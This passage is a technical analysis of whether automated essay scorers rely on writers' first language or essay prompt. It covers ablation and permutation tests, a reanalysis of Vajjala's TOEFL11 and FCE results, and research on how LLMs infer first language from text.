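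A larger sample makes this mistake more likely because the leftover association is easier to detect. An ablation test on 12,000 essays can show a convincing drop in accuracy that reflects only imperfect text features.

### What the extra accuracy costs

The last column of the table shows how the model with L1 achieves its gain. If a writer from group A and a writer from group B both have a text measure of 1, and the error variance is 2, the model predicts 0.67 for the writer from group A and 0 for the writer from group B. Since their text measures are the same, the whole difference comes from the L1 label.

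Among equally proficient writers, the model with L1 predicts scores 0.67 points lower on average for those from group B, because their text measures are the same on average. The model without L1 predicts 0.38 for both writers in the example. It explains 0.08 less of the variance, but it gives the same score to everyone with the same text measure, which seems much more important in a test that decides university places or visas.

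However, because its measure is poor, the text-only model pulls every prediction towards the overall average. Its average prediction is 0.19 for group A and −0.19 for group B, when the true averages are 0.5 and −0.5, so it scores group A about 0.31 points too low on average and group B 0.31 points too high. The model with L1 gets both group averages right. Reporting the text measure itself as the score would also get both averages right, and would treat identical texts alike, but its errors would have a variance of 2, more than the 1.25 that comes from giving everyone the overall average. A better text measure reduces both problems. With an error variance of 0.1, the model with L1 has a gap of only 0.09 between identical texts from the two groups, and the text-only model's group averages are off by only 0.04.

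Accuracy can also drop because the removed label was making scores fairer. Suppose the two groups are equally proficient, but the text measure is one point higher for group A at the same proficiency, perhaps because it rewards length and speakers of that language tend to write longer essays. Proficiency again has a variance of 1 within each group, and the error variance is 0.1. The L1-only baseline is now zero, since both groups have the same average score. But adding L1 raises the explained variance from 0.741 to 0.909, because the model can use the label to subtract group A's extra point. Without the label, equally proficient writers from the two groups get predictions 0.74 points apart on average.

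Accuracy can therefore drop even when the baseline is zero, and the drop doesn't show whether the label was harmful. The direction of the label's effect helps distinguish the cases. In the first example, the label moves predictions towards the group's average score. In the second, the groups have the same average score, and the label corrects a text measure that favours one of them.

Prompts can have a legitimate effect of this kind. The ASAP prompts have different score ranges, so a scorer needs to know the prompt to use the right scale. Removing the prompt label would lower accuracy even for a model that judged the writing perfectly.

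### When the text gives the label away

We can add a second text feature to the first example, which has an error variance of 2. Everyone in group A puts a space before each question mark, and nobody in group B does. This feature has no bearing on proficiency, but it identifies each writer's L1 perfectly.

The full model uses the text measure, the question-mark feature and the L1 label, and explains 0.467 of the variance. An ablation test that removes only the label and retrains the model leaves this figure unchanged, because the model can use the question-mark feature instead. Yet the retrained model's predictions for writers with the same text measure still differ by 0.67 points, depending on where they put their spaces. Removing both the label and the question-mark feature lowers the explained variance to 0.385 and removes this difference.

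Real essays rarely contain a perfect marker of the writer's first language (L1), but Gayed notes that L1 affects organisation, syntax, errors and word choice, so a scorer that has the full text may not need the L1 label. With an imperfect marker, the drop would be between zero and 0.082.

No drop in accuracy can therefore mean either that the scorer measures proficiency so well that L1 adds nothing, or that it already infers L1 from the text. The scorer's overall performance suggests which is more likely. In the toy model, L1 alone explains 20% of the variance. A scorer that explains 93% has little to gain from the L1 label. A scorer that explains only 47% should improve when the label is added, and if it doesn't, it has probably already inferred L1 from the text. This is only a hint, because real features don't have the toy model's simple random errors.

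### Shuffling or blanking the label

Retraining a large model several times takes a lot of computation, and a test provider may not allow it. It takes less computation to keep the trained model, shuffle the L1 labels among the test essays and measure how much worse the predictions get. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) define this measure, model reliance, as the error after shuffling divided by the original error.

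Retraining without L1 and shuffling the L1 labels give different results even in the toy model. With an error variance of 2 and no question-mark feature, retraining lowers the explained variance from 0.467 to 0.385, and shuffling lowers it to 0.289. Shuffling lowers it further because half of the writers now have the wrong label, and the model still gives that label the same weight. The retrained model gives more weight to the text instead.

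Retraining is the right test for a developer who is deciding whether to collect writers' first languages at all, because it measures how much accuracy the scorer would lose without them. Fisher and colleagues point out that retraining compares two models, so the result doesn't show how much either one relies on the input. An auditor who wants to know how much a scorer already in use depends on the first-language label should keep that model fixed and shuffle the labels.

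Like retraining, shuffling the L1 label can miss a model's reliance on L1 when the text also contains a marker of it. With the question-mark feature back in the data, a model can put all its weight for L1 on the label, all of it on the feature, or half on each. These three models make identical predictions on the original essays and have the same gap of 0.67 points. Shuffling the label lowers explained variance by 0.178 for the first model, 0.044 for the one that splits the weight, and 0 for the one that uses only the feature. Fisher and colleagues address this problem by examining the full range of reliance on an input among models that predict about equally well.

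Another problem with shuffling is that it produces combinations that don't exist when the inputs are related, as prompt and text always are. For example, it can pair an essay about tour guides with the label of a prompt about young people. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, compare this to testing a medical model on pregnant men. The model's training data included no such cases, so its prediction may be almost arbitrary.

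They demonstrated the effect with simulated data from a known formula with ten inputs. When two of the inputs had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling made both look more important than three others with exactly the same weight in the formula, and often more important than one with a larger weight. This happened with random forests and neural networks, which are flexible models, but not with linear regression. It is therefore a serious concern for fine-tuned language models. (The toy model is a linear regression, so its larger loss under shuffling comes only from the wrong labels.)

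Hooker and Mentch recommend several alternatives. One is to remove the input and retrain the model. Another is to shuffle the L1 labels in the training data and train a new model, which turns the label into noise but keeps the number of inputs the same. A third is to shuffle only among cases where the other inputs are similar, for example by exchanging L1 labels between essays whose text could plausibly have come from either group. According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), this method estimates the same quantity as removing the input and retraining. It doesn't require a new scorer, but it does require a good estimate of how likely each L1 is, given the text.

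These methods all assign little importance to inputs that duplicate each other, so none of them would expose the question-mark feature if the analyst tested only the label. Hooker and Mentch advise removing related inputs together and retraining the model.

Blanking the label in a fixed model is no safer than shuffling it. If the model represents group A as 1 and group B as 0, setting every label to 0 assigns everyone to group B. In the toy model, this again lowers the explained variance to 0.289. Setting every label halfway between the groups gives 0.378, close to the retrained model's 0.385, but this works only because the label is a number with a meaningful midpoint. If a language model was trained on inputs that always included a line stating the writer's L1, its predictions may change when the line is missing simply because the format is unfamiliar. Blanking works much better when the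 analyst also does it during training, which amounts to removing the label.

For a scorer that takes L1 as an input and can't be retrained, the most informative check is to score each essay several times with different L1 labels. In the toy model, changing the label from A to B lowers every prediction by 0.67 points, a penalty that a difference in accuracy doesn't measure. But this check, too, only detects use of the label itself.

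### What each result allows one to conclude

The table uses L1 as the example, but the same reasoning applies to prompts. "No drop" means the interval is narrow enough to exclude any drop that would matter.

| Result after retraining without L1 | What follows | What doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | The full model uses the L1 label, which adds information that this type of model didn't get from its other inputs. | That L1 affects human scores at the same proficiency, that the label makes scores less fair, or that the retrained model makes no use of L1. |
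| No drop | The scorer can do without the label at no real cost in accuracy. | That the scorer measures only proficiency. It may infer L1 from the text. |
| Interval too wide to tell | The test needs more essays or more training runs. | That the label makes no difference. |

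## A worked case: removing prompt and first language on two exam corpora

Vajjala's study of learner essays (preprint December 2016, journal version 2018) comes close to a full ablation test for prompt and first language (L1). Vajjala trained a scorer with both labels among its inputs, removed the prompt, then removed L1 as well, and repeated this with eleven smaller sets of text features. The scorer is an older type, built on hand-designed measurements rather than a large language model, which makes it easier to see what each kind of measurement contributes.

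When the model used all the features, removing the prompt and first-language (L1) labels barely changed its accuracy. When it used only some groups of discourse features, removing the L1 label lowered accuracy by as much as 12.7 points. Vajjala took this as a sign that speakers of different languages use discourse markers differently, but there is a simpler explanation.

### How the scorer worked

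Vajjala took the essays from the part of TOEFL11 used as the training set for a competition in guessing writers' first languages. *A Report on the First Native Language Identification Shared Task* (Tetreault, Blanchard and Cahill, 2013) describes this set, which has 900 essays for each of eleven languages. Vajjala used all 1,069 low-band essays and a sample of 1,069 from each of the other two bands, 3,207 in total.

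The scorer had 114 text features. One was essay length, five measured vocabulary variety, 27 measured the use of different parts of speech, 28 measured sentence complexity, and four measured errors. The other 49 measured discourse, or how sentences connect. They covered connectives such as "however", pronouns and articles, words that recur between sentences, the grammatical roles of the people and things mentioned, and chains of references to the same person or thing. The prompt and the writer's first language were two additional categorical inputs. Vajjala left out counts of particular words and phrases, partly because these depend on the topic.

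A linear support vector machine assigned each essay a band by comparing the weighted sum of its features with a cut-off. Each first language had its own weight. Vajjala measured accuracy with ten-fold cross-validation and also trained a regression model that treated the bands as the numbers 1, 2 and 3.

Vajjala's full model put 73.2% of the essays in the right band and confused low with high on only 12. Its QWK, calculated here from the published results, is 0.79. Gayed's fine-tuned language model reached 0.702, but on a sample where more than half of the essays were medium. With the three bands weighted equally, its accuracy is 71.8% and its QWK 0.75. Vajjala's model also had an easier task, because it trained on essays about the same eight prompts and Gayed's did not. Gayed mentions that Liu, Lu and Qi reached 0.81 in 2025 with GPT models fine-tuned on 3,192 essays from the corpus, so Vajjala's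 older model doesn't seem to be far behind on this data.

### What happened without the labels

The table lists the feature sets by their accuracy without the prompt or L1 label. The drop is the accuracy lost when L1 is removed after the prompt.

| Features (number) | Accuracy with prompt and L1 | Without prompt | Without prompt or L1 | Drop from removing L1 | Correlation with both labels | Correlation without either |
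|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (114) | 73.2% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Vocabulary variety (5) | 67.4% | 68.0% | 66.9% | 1.1 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Parts of speech (27) | 68.2% | 67.8% | 66.4% | 1.4 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Essay length (1) | 66.3% | 66.3% | 64.3% | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Syntax (28) | 63.6% | 63.3% | 61.1% | 2.2 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| All discourse (49) | 61.4% | 61.8% | 59.2% | 2.6 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
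| Word overlap (8) | 56.8% | 56.8% | 52.4% | 4.4 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Errors (4) | 51.0% | 51.3% | 48.2% | 3.1 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Pronouns and articles (10) | 48.8% | 48.8% | 42.0% | 6.8 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Grammatical roles (16) | 49.0% | 49.0% | 40.5% | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Reference chains (8) | 48.7% | 48.7% | 39.4% | 9.3 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Connectives (7) | 48.7% | 48.7% | 36.0% | 12.7 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

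With all the features, removing both labels lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, or about six essays. The standard error of a single accuracy figure here is about 0.8 points, so this is not evidence that accuracy fell. Whether it is evidence that accuracy held steady depends on how many essays only one version scored correctly, which Vajjala doesn't report. If there were fewer than about 240 of these among the 3,207 essays, the paired interval would exclude a drop of one point. A count that low seems likely for two models that share 114 inputs, although cross-validation makes such intervals less reliable.

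So this scorer didn't need the labels, but the result doesn't show whether it inferred L1 from the text. In the toy model of a noisy text measure, adding the L1 label would raise a correlation of 0.80 by only about 0.02. Given some sampling noise and rounding to two decimals, the reported figures can't show whether a gain that small is absent.

### Why connectives seemed to depend on first language

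Vajjala offers no mechanism for the large drops at the bottom of the table. The suggestion is that people with different first languages use discourse markers differently across the proficiency levels, which would make L1 a useful input for a scorer that measures discourse. If the scorer benefited from such differences, L1 and the discourse features together should predict the band better than L1 alone.

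The four weakest groups of discourse features don't appear to improve predictions beyond what the writer's first language (L1) provides. With the three bands equal in size, L1 alone gives an estimated accuracy of 49.5% and a correlation of 0.42. Combined with L1, these groups each had an accuracy between 48.7% and 49.0% and a correlation of 0.40. Connectives without the L1 label reached 36.0% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A model that ignored the connectives and gave each writer the most common band for their L1 would have done about as well as the one Vajjala trained.

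The correlations match even more closely if we account for the training method. The estimate of 0.42 assumes that a model with only the L1 label predicts each group's mean band. Support vector regression penalises errors roughly in proportion to their size, not their square, which favours predicting the group's median. In the balanced data, the median is low for Arabic and Japanese speakers, high for German and Hindi speakers, and medium for everyone else. Predicting these medians gives a correlation of 0.39 with the actual bands.

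The four groups of features also gave suspiciously similar results when L1 was included, with the best getting only about ten more essays right than the worst. The groups measure quite different things, and without the labels the gap was about 190 essays. Presumably all four models were mostly predicting the usual band for the writer's L1.

A linear model couldn't have learned much about L1-specific discourse anyway. It can add a fixed bonus or penalty for Japanese speakers, but it must give connectives the same weight for them as for Spanish speakers. If Japanese speakers used more connectives than other writers at every level, the model could use the L1 label to subtract the excess, but then L1 and connectives together should have beaten L1 alone.

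The size of the drop depends mostly on how weak the features are, whether or not they measure discourse. The error features don't measure discourse, yet their correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.40 without the labels. All 49 discourse features together lost only 2.6 points when L1 was removed. We would expect this pattern if the label supplies group averages, which help most when the text features are weak. On this reading, the 12.7 points are roughly the gap between two weak predictors, L1 at about 49% and connectives at 36%.

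### Evidence that the groups do write differently

Writers with different first languages may still differ in how they use discourse markers. Horbach, Poitz and Palmer, in *Using Shallow Syntactic Features to Measure Influences of L1 and Proficiency Level*, compared three-word patterns in the same corpus. Among medium-band writers, Japanese speakers began sentences with "First," and "Therefore," more often than learners in general, and German speakers overused patterns from phrases such as "On the other hand". Most of the overused patterns they checked by hand were grammatical, so these are differences of style more than mistakes.

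To test whether such differences help a scorer, Horbach and colleagues trained a classifier for each L1 and compared it with classifiers trained on mixed samples of the same size. The L1-specific classifiers were 1.7 to 3.8 percentage points more accurate, depending on the features. With five simple measures of length and vocabulary, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.5%. They treat this as an early sign that L1 information can improve proficiency classification.

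But a classifier trained only on German speakers also learns that German speakers usually score high. On the full corpus, predicting from L1 alone beats always guessing "medium" by 3.9 points, more than any of these gains. The comparison therefore has the same problem as Vajjala's. Horbach and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by adding an L1 label to the mixed classifiers, so that those classifiers had the group averages but not separate weights for each language.

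### The comparisons that would settle it

Vajjala's table has no row for L1 alone, so the argument above depends on a baseline estimated from the full corpus of 12,100 essays, and the sample of 3,207 could have a slightly different mix of languages. The connectives could also contain information that this model didn't use, because a support vector machine may ignore weak evidence when the label already makes one band much more likely. In the full regression model, which also includes the other features, the number of temporal connectives has the second-largest positive weight.

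A few more versions of the scorer, trained and tested on the same essays, would decide between the explanations:

| Version to train | Expected if L1 supplies only group averages | Expected if the link between discourse and score depends on L1 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 alone | Accuracy of about 49% | Accuracy clearly below that of L1 with connectives |
| L1, connectives and the product of each connective feature with each L1 | No improvement over L1 and connectives | An improvement |
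| Connectives with and without L1, on a sample with equal bands within each L1 | No gain from the label | A gain may remain |

The L1-only version is the easiest because it needs no text processing, and it would probably have been enough to prevent the misreading. The version with products can represent a different use of connectives in each first language, which Vajjala's linear model couldn't. It adds 77 inputs, one for each pairing of seven connective features with eleven languages, so it needs a test on held-out essays to check that any improvement is real.

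If each L1 group had the same number of essays in every band, the L1-only baseline would perform at chance. Any gain from adding the L1 label would then come from correcting for each group's habits. The analyst would have to leave out at least the German speakers, who wrote too few low-band essays.

### Why the FCE result is weak evidence

Vajjala also trained the scorer on the FCE exam scripts from 2000 and tested it on the 97 from 2001. Its predictions correlated with the human scores at 0.64 and were off by an average of 3.6 points on a scale from 1 to 40. Removing the prompt or L1 had no significant effect for any group of features, so Vajjala published only the results with both labels included.

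Because the two years have no prompts in common, even a model that relied heavily on the prompt label in training would have shown little or no drop on this test set when the label was removed. Vajjala also ran ten-fold cross-validation on the scripts from 2000, where the same prompts can occur in training and testing, and got a correlation of 0.63. Repeating that run without the prompt label would have been a better test.

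The result for L1 is a little more informative, but it comes from only 97 scripts. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.64 runs from about 0.51 to 0.74. Yannakoudakis and colleagues had reached 0.74 on the same scripts with a different scorer, and Vajjala found that the difference was not statistically significant. Two versions of one scorer produce more similar scores than two unrelated scorers do, so the test could detect a somewhat smaller difference between them, but it could still easily miss a drop of a few hundredths.

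The L1 label also seems to have had little predictive value on this test set. With both labels included, connectives correlated with the score at only 0.04, compared with 0.40 on TOEFL11. Most first languages in FCE have too few scripts to learn from, and Vajjala adds that some in the training scripts don't occur in the test scripts. The lack of an effect here therefore neither contradicts the TOEFL11 results nor confirms that FCE scorers don't use L1 as a shortcut.

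### How much of the accuracy is essay length

In Vajjala's TOEFL11 results, essay length is a more serious alternative to proficiency as an explanation for the scores than prompt or first language. A model given only the word count put 64.3% of the essays in the right band, while guessing would get a third right. Adding the other 113 features raised accuracy by only 8.7 percentage points.

A calculation based on essay length reproduces this result. Blanchard and colleagues report average lengths of 229, 339 and 401 words for low, medium and high essays, with standard deviations of 86, 61 and 72. If the lengths in each band are normally distributed, calling every essay below about 277 words low, every essay above about 378 high and the rest medium puts about 64% of a balanced sample in the right band.

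More proficient writers can probably write more in an exam, so essay length is partly evidence of proficiency. But candidates can also pad their essays, and length varies with L1. On all eight prompts, German and Hindi speakers wrote longer essays on average than Arabic and Japanese speakers. A model that gives longer essays higher scores would therefore reproduce some of the score differences between these groups, even if it had no L1 labels.

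Removing the length feature would still leave the scorer with information about length, because other features depend on it, including the number of sentences and corrected type-token ratio. The latter measures vocabulary variety by dividing the number of different words by the square root of twice the total number of words. Both features, along with length itself, are among the ten that ranked highest in Vajjala's feature selection on TOEFL11. A model using only those ten features reached a correlation of 0.76.

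Vajjala used partial correlations to check whether individual features were merely standing in for length. A partial correlation measures how closely a feature $x$ and the score $y$ are related once the linear effect of length $z$ has been taken out of both:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

| Feature | Corpus | Correlation with score | Correlation controlling for length |
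|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected type-token ratio | TOEFL11 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Corrected type-token ratio | FCE | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Average length of a reference chain | TOEFL11 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| Average length of a reference chain | FCE | −0.43 | −0.42 |

On TOEFL11, controlling for length halved the correlation between vocabulary variety and the score. In the ablation table, length has a correlation of 0.65 with the score. If vocabulary variety also has a correlation of 0.65 with length, its partial correlation with the score is $(0.60 - 0.42)/0.58$, or about 0.31. Much, but not all, of the apparent credit for a varied vocabulary was shared with length.

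On FCE, controlling for text length barely changed the correlation between reference chains and the score. This is surprising because a short text can't contain a very long chain, so one might expect the feature to depend heavily on length. Vajjala concludes that a feature's dependence on length can come from the corpus rather than the feature itself.

Length mattered much less on FCE than on TOEFL11. On FCE, its correlation with the score was only 0.31, even with both labels included, and the full model gave longer scripts slightly lower predictions, other features being equal. On TOEFL11, length had the largest positive weight of any feature. The FCE tasks ask for 200 to 400 words, whereas TOEFL11 essays range from 2 to 876, so FCE probably has less variation in length for a model to use. When Yannakoudakis and colleagues removed script length from their own FCE scorer, its correlation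 fell only from 0.741 to 0.734.

Partial correlations can't show whether length is a legitimate part of the score. If stronger writers produce longer essays because they are more fluent, controlling for length removes some evidence of proficiency along with the effect of padding. A more direct check would be to compare essays of similar length and see whether the scorer still ranks them as the human raters did.

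### Why a prompt label is a poor test of topic effects

Removing the prompt changed accuracy on TOEFL11 by no more than 0.6 points for any set of features, and in three cases accuracy rose slightly. An essay's topic could still influence this scorer, because Vajjala represented the prompt only as a category, and in a linear model a category can only shift all the scores on a prompt up or down by the same amount. This shift helps when average scores differ between prompts, or when the text features run higher on some prompts at the same level of proficiency. Average scores in TOEFL11 seem to differ little between prompts, so the label had little to add.

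Topic can affect individual features without producing a useful shift. One prompt may lead writers to use more proper nouns or repeat the same few words, and a feature that predicts proficiency well on that prompt may predict it less well on another. A model would need different weights for each prompt to allow for this. Vajjala acknowledges that the features don't account for prompt-specific vocabulary, and recommends modelling it explicitly in future work.

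The scorer also has no feature that compares the essay with the question. If someone answered the prompt about tour guides with an essay about cars, only the prompt label could reveal the mismatch, and the label has almost no effect on the result. The essay would probably get about the same band as under the right prompt. So the small effect of the label isn't wholly reassuring, because a scorer should detect when an essay doesn't answer the question.

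Removing the prompt label also left the topic in the essays. One TOEFL11 prompt asks whether there will be fewer cars in use in twenty years. Even after replacing every word with its part of speech, Horbach and colleagues could see that writers often reused the phrase "In twenty years". Vajjala's features are less sensitive to such phrases than a scorer that processes the words themselves. A fine-tuned language model receives the whole phrase, so removing its prompt label would be an even weaker test of whether topic affects the score.

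## When the essay itself reveals the topic and the writer's first language

Deleting the prompt label from a TOEFL11 essay leaves most evidence of the prompt in the text. An essay about tour guides mentions tours and guides, and writers borrow phrases from the question. Horbach and colleagues found that TOEFL11 writers used the pattern of word classes in "young people enjoy" 2.75 times as often as British and American students did, partly because one prompt asks whether young people enjoy life more than older people do. The writer's first language also affects errors and phrasing, though a human reader would miss many of these signs.

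This limits what an ablation test can find. The information that a label $C$ adds about the score $Y$ can't exceed the uncertainty about the label that remains once the text $X$ is known:

$$I(Y; C \mid X) \le H(C \mid X)$$

If the text fully determines the writer's L1, as the question-mark feature did in the toy model, the right-hand side is zero. A scorer that makes full use of the text then predicts scores equally well without the L1 label.

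### How accurately software identifies first language

Native language identification has become very accurate. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, used Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, without training it for the task. They placed a sentence before each essay stating that a learner with a particular first language wrote it, and did this for nine languages in turn. For each language $\ell$, they added up the log probabilities that the model gave to the words of the essay:

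$$S(\ell) = \sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid \ell, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The predicted language is the one with the highest total. It was correct for 96.0% of 900 TOEFL11 essays, compared with 11% for guessing. The researchers had already masked names, places, nationalities and non-English words. Computing for the whole study, including a smaller model, cost about $19.

TOEFL11 has been available for years, so Llama's training data may have included some of the essays. But the method also reached 92.0% accuracy on essays from Write & Improve, an online practice site, and 84.1% on transcripts of spoken English from speakers of six languages. Neither collection was public when Meta released the model. Exam topics don't explain the accuracy either, because Nicholls and Alperin (2025) fine-tuned models on Reddit comments and still identified the first language of over 90% of TOEFL11 writers. *Native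 Language Identification with Large Language Models* (Zhang and Salle, 2023) reported 91.7% accuracy on all eleven TOEFL11 languages with GPT-4.

An error rate of 4% puts a number on the limit above. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that with $k$ possible languages and an error rate of $e$,

$$H(C \mid X) \le h(e) + e \log_2 (k-1)$$

where $h(e)$ is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability $e$. For nine equally common languages, the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.36 bits, compared with 3.17 bits before anyone looks at the text. The essay therefore contains at least 89% of the information in the L1 label. A scorer that uses text less well than Llama does can still gain from the label. A large fine-tuned model has much less to gain, so finding no drop in accuracy is close to what we should expect whether or not it uses L1.

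### What gives the first language away

Names and places are the most obvious clues to a writer's first language, and language models give them too much weight. In *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama 3.3 70B could identify the first language of French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers from their TOEFL11 essays. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false positives against misses, was 96.5 out of 100. When the researchers added a sign-off to each essay with a name and address that pointed to the wrong language, F1 fell to 24.6, even though the model was instructed to ignore such clues. Yet the model didn't need names to classify the original essays, as F1 was still 96.4 after the people, places and organisations in them were blanked out.

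Much of the remaining evidence is in the language itself. *Tracing L1 Interference in English Learner Writing Using a Longitudinal Corpus* (Acharya, Liebl and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from postgraduate students in the United States. A Chinese speaker followed a Chinese construction and wrote "in the learning aspect" instead of "in terms of learning". An Arabic speaker spelled "attend" as "attande". Vietnamese speakers can confuse "experiment" with "experience" because one Vietnamese word covers both.

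Correct usage can also reveal a writer's first language (L1). According to Horbach and colleagues, medium-band German speakers tend to leave out the comma after an opening phrase such as "At this point", and French speakers use "we" and "you" more than other learners do. Sentence structure alone reveals a lot about L1. In *Investigating Linguistic Abilities of LLMs for Native Language Identification*, Uluslu and Schneider (2025) replaced content words with their parts of speech. Accuracy dropped sharply at first, but after fine-tuning, the models identified L1 well from structural features.

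### Whether GPT-4o's scores depend on the background it infers

A model that can identify a writer's first language when asked may not use it when scoring. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between the two in GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI. They tested it on essays from PERSUADE, a corpus of over 25,000 argumentative essays by American school students. Their sample had 5,592 essays on six topics, including 561 by non-native speakers of English.

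Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o in one session whether each writer was a native speaker, and in another to score the essay from 1 to 6 using the rubric and three scored examples. They then separated the essays whose writers GPT-4o had identified correctly from those where its answer was wrong or "uncertain". When GPT-4o had identified the writer correctly, its scores for non-native speakers were off by 0.21 points more on average than its scores for native speakers. In the other group, its scores for non-native speakers were off by 0.04 points less. QWK over all essays was 0.629.

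Yang and colleagues conclude that bias is more pronounced when the model recognises a writer's background. But GPT-4o was less good at recognising it than the reported accuracy of 75% to 87% suggests. The third column here is a new calculation from their counts:

| Topic | Non-native writers | Accuracy of always answering "native" | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer projects | 26 of 875 | 97.0% | 86.8% |
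| Mandatory extracurricular activities | 60 of 839 | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Cell phones at school | 32 of 813 | 96.1% | 79.4% |
| Grades for extracurricular activities | 37 of 807 | 95.4% | 75.3% |
| Community service | 32 of 760 | 95.8% | 84.1% |
| Distance learning | 374 of 1,498 | 75.0% | 86.2% |

On five of the six topics, labeling every writer a native speaker would have been more accurate than GPT-4o. The model made about 770 wrong identifications on those topics, which had only 187 non-native writers in total, so it must have mistaken at least 580 or so native speakers for non-native ones.

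The non-native writers whom GPT-4o identified were probably those with the most visibly non-native English, and the native writers it identified were probably the more fluent ones. Comparing scoring errors between these two groups therefore partly compares weak writing with strong writing. A scorer that never inferred anyone's background could still make larger errors on weak writing. Yang and colleagues accounted for the human score in one of their measures, and the effect remained, but essays with the same score on a six-point scale can still differ quite a lot.

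The pooled result also confounds first language with prompt, so part of the apparent first-language effect comes from which question people answered. Two-thirds of the non-native writers but only 22% of the native ones chose distance learning, the topic on which GPT-4o's average error was largest. Among correctly identified writers, the study's regression gives a gap between non-native and native speakers of 0.42 points over all topics, but 0.24 for distance learning alone.

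It isn't clear whether GPT-4o marked non-native writers down. The regression must use signed errors, because the average error for one topic is negative, but the published tables don't show whether a positive error means the score was too high or too low.

### First language in the hidden state of a fine-tuned scorer

In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) fine-tuned XLNet, an older language model, to score PERSUADE essays. The model reached a QWK of 0.864 on 10,356 test essays. It turns each essay into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and a final layer converts these numbers into a score. Kwako and Ormerod kept everything up to the hidden state fixed and trained a new final layer to predict the student's group. A small classifier trained on a model's internal numbers is called a probe.

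The corpus records whether a school had identified the student as an English-language learner, which is related to L1 but distinct from it. On the distance-learning topic, the probe's predictions agreed with this status at a kappa of 0.75. A separate XLNet model trained directly on the essays to predict the status reached 0.77, so the scorer had kept nearly all the information about it that XLNet could extract. On the other topics, the probe's kappa was 0.33 or less.

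Some of this information could simply reflect proficiency. Human raters gave English-language learners an average score of 2.69, compared with 3.35 for other students. Any hidden state that predicts scores well will therefore predict learner status to some extent.

Kwako and Ormerod say they can't tell whether the scorer uses the information. To see why, suppose the hidden state consists of two numbers, $p$, which measures proficiency, and $g$, which is $+1$ for one first-language group and $-1$ for the other. If the final layer outputs $p$ and gives $g$ a weight of zero, a probe can identify every writer's group, but changing $g$ has no effect on any score.

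Their own results don't show a clear connection between the two. At the same human score, XLNet scored English-language learners 0.28 standard deviations lower than other students on distance learning, where the probe worked well. On a topic about a supposed face on Mars, the gap was 0.33 and the probe's kappa was 0. (A kappa of 0 may only mean that the group was too small for the probe to learn from, and neither gap was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.)

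To show that a scorer uses the writer's first language (L1), the analyst has to change the evidence of L1 and see whether the scores change. The simplest way is to remove other evidence of L1 along with the label.

### Masking the words that reveal the topic

An analyst can hide the prompt by deleting words that are much more common in essays on that prompt than in others, or by replacing every content word with its part of speech. The second method is more thorough but can lower accuracy. Horbach and colleagues kept function words such as "the" and "of", replaced most other words with part-of-speech tags, and counted the 500 three-word patterns that were most common in native English. A classifier using only these counts put 46.7% of TOEFL11 essays in the right band, compared with 54.3% for labeling every essay medium.

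That result is poor partly because the model used 500 features with only about 1,100 training essays. When the researchers selected the most useful patterns, accuracy rose to 59.1%, though the selection inflates this figure. But masking content words removes the writer's vocabulary, a large part of what a writing test should measure, and the evidence that the essay answers the question.

Deleting only the topic words does less damage, but the analyst then needs to check that it worked. One way is to train a classifier to predict the prompt from the masked essays. If the classifier still does much better than chance, the scorer can detect the prompt too. Even when tags replace all the words, the tag pattern of a phrase such as "In twenty years" can remain recognisable.

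Masking topic words also does little to hide the writer's L1, which fine-tuned models can identify from structure alone.

### Correcting errors before scoring

If learners' errors reveal their first language, correcting the errors might hide it. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, tested this on 450 Write & Improve essays, 50 for each of nine languages. GPT-4o identified the writer's L1 from the original text and from four edited versions:

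| Version of the essay | L1 correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% |
| Minimal correction by human experts | 85.1% |
| Minimal correction by software | 84.2% |
| Free correction by GPT-4o mini | 64.9% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o mini | 28.7% |

Human correction of the errors made a difference to only about 17 of the 450 essays. In one essay by a Hindi speaker, the corrections left in place the writer's habit of opening sentences with "As we know" and phrases such as "to live well in this world", which are grammatical but may reflect Hindi expressions or Indian English. GPT-4o identified the writer's first language as Hindi from the original and the corrected versions. After the paraphrase, which removed most of these habits, it guessed Chinese with low confidence.

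Minimal correction is therefore a poor way to remove L1 from a scorer's input, because it removes the grammar and spelling errors that human raters take into account but leaves nearly all the evidence of L1. Paraphrasing hides the L1 of most writers, but the resulting English is largely GPT-4o mini's, so a score for it would reveal little about the learner.

Accuracy after paraphrasing was still well above the 11% expected from guessing. It was highest for Spanish speakers, at 48%, partly because GPT-4o often answered Spanish when it had little evidence. Accuracy was 46% for Hindi speakers and 40% for Chinese speakers, and Uluslu and colleagues suggest that some phrasing and cultural content survived in their essays.

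### Erasing first language from the hidden state

A third approach leaves the essay alone and changes the scorer's hidden state. The analyst trains a probe to predict L1 from the hidden state $h$. If the probe is linear, it relies on a single direction $v$ (for two L1 groups), and the analyst can remove that direction from every essay's hidden state:

$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

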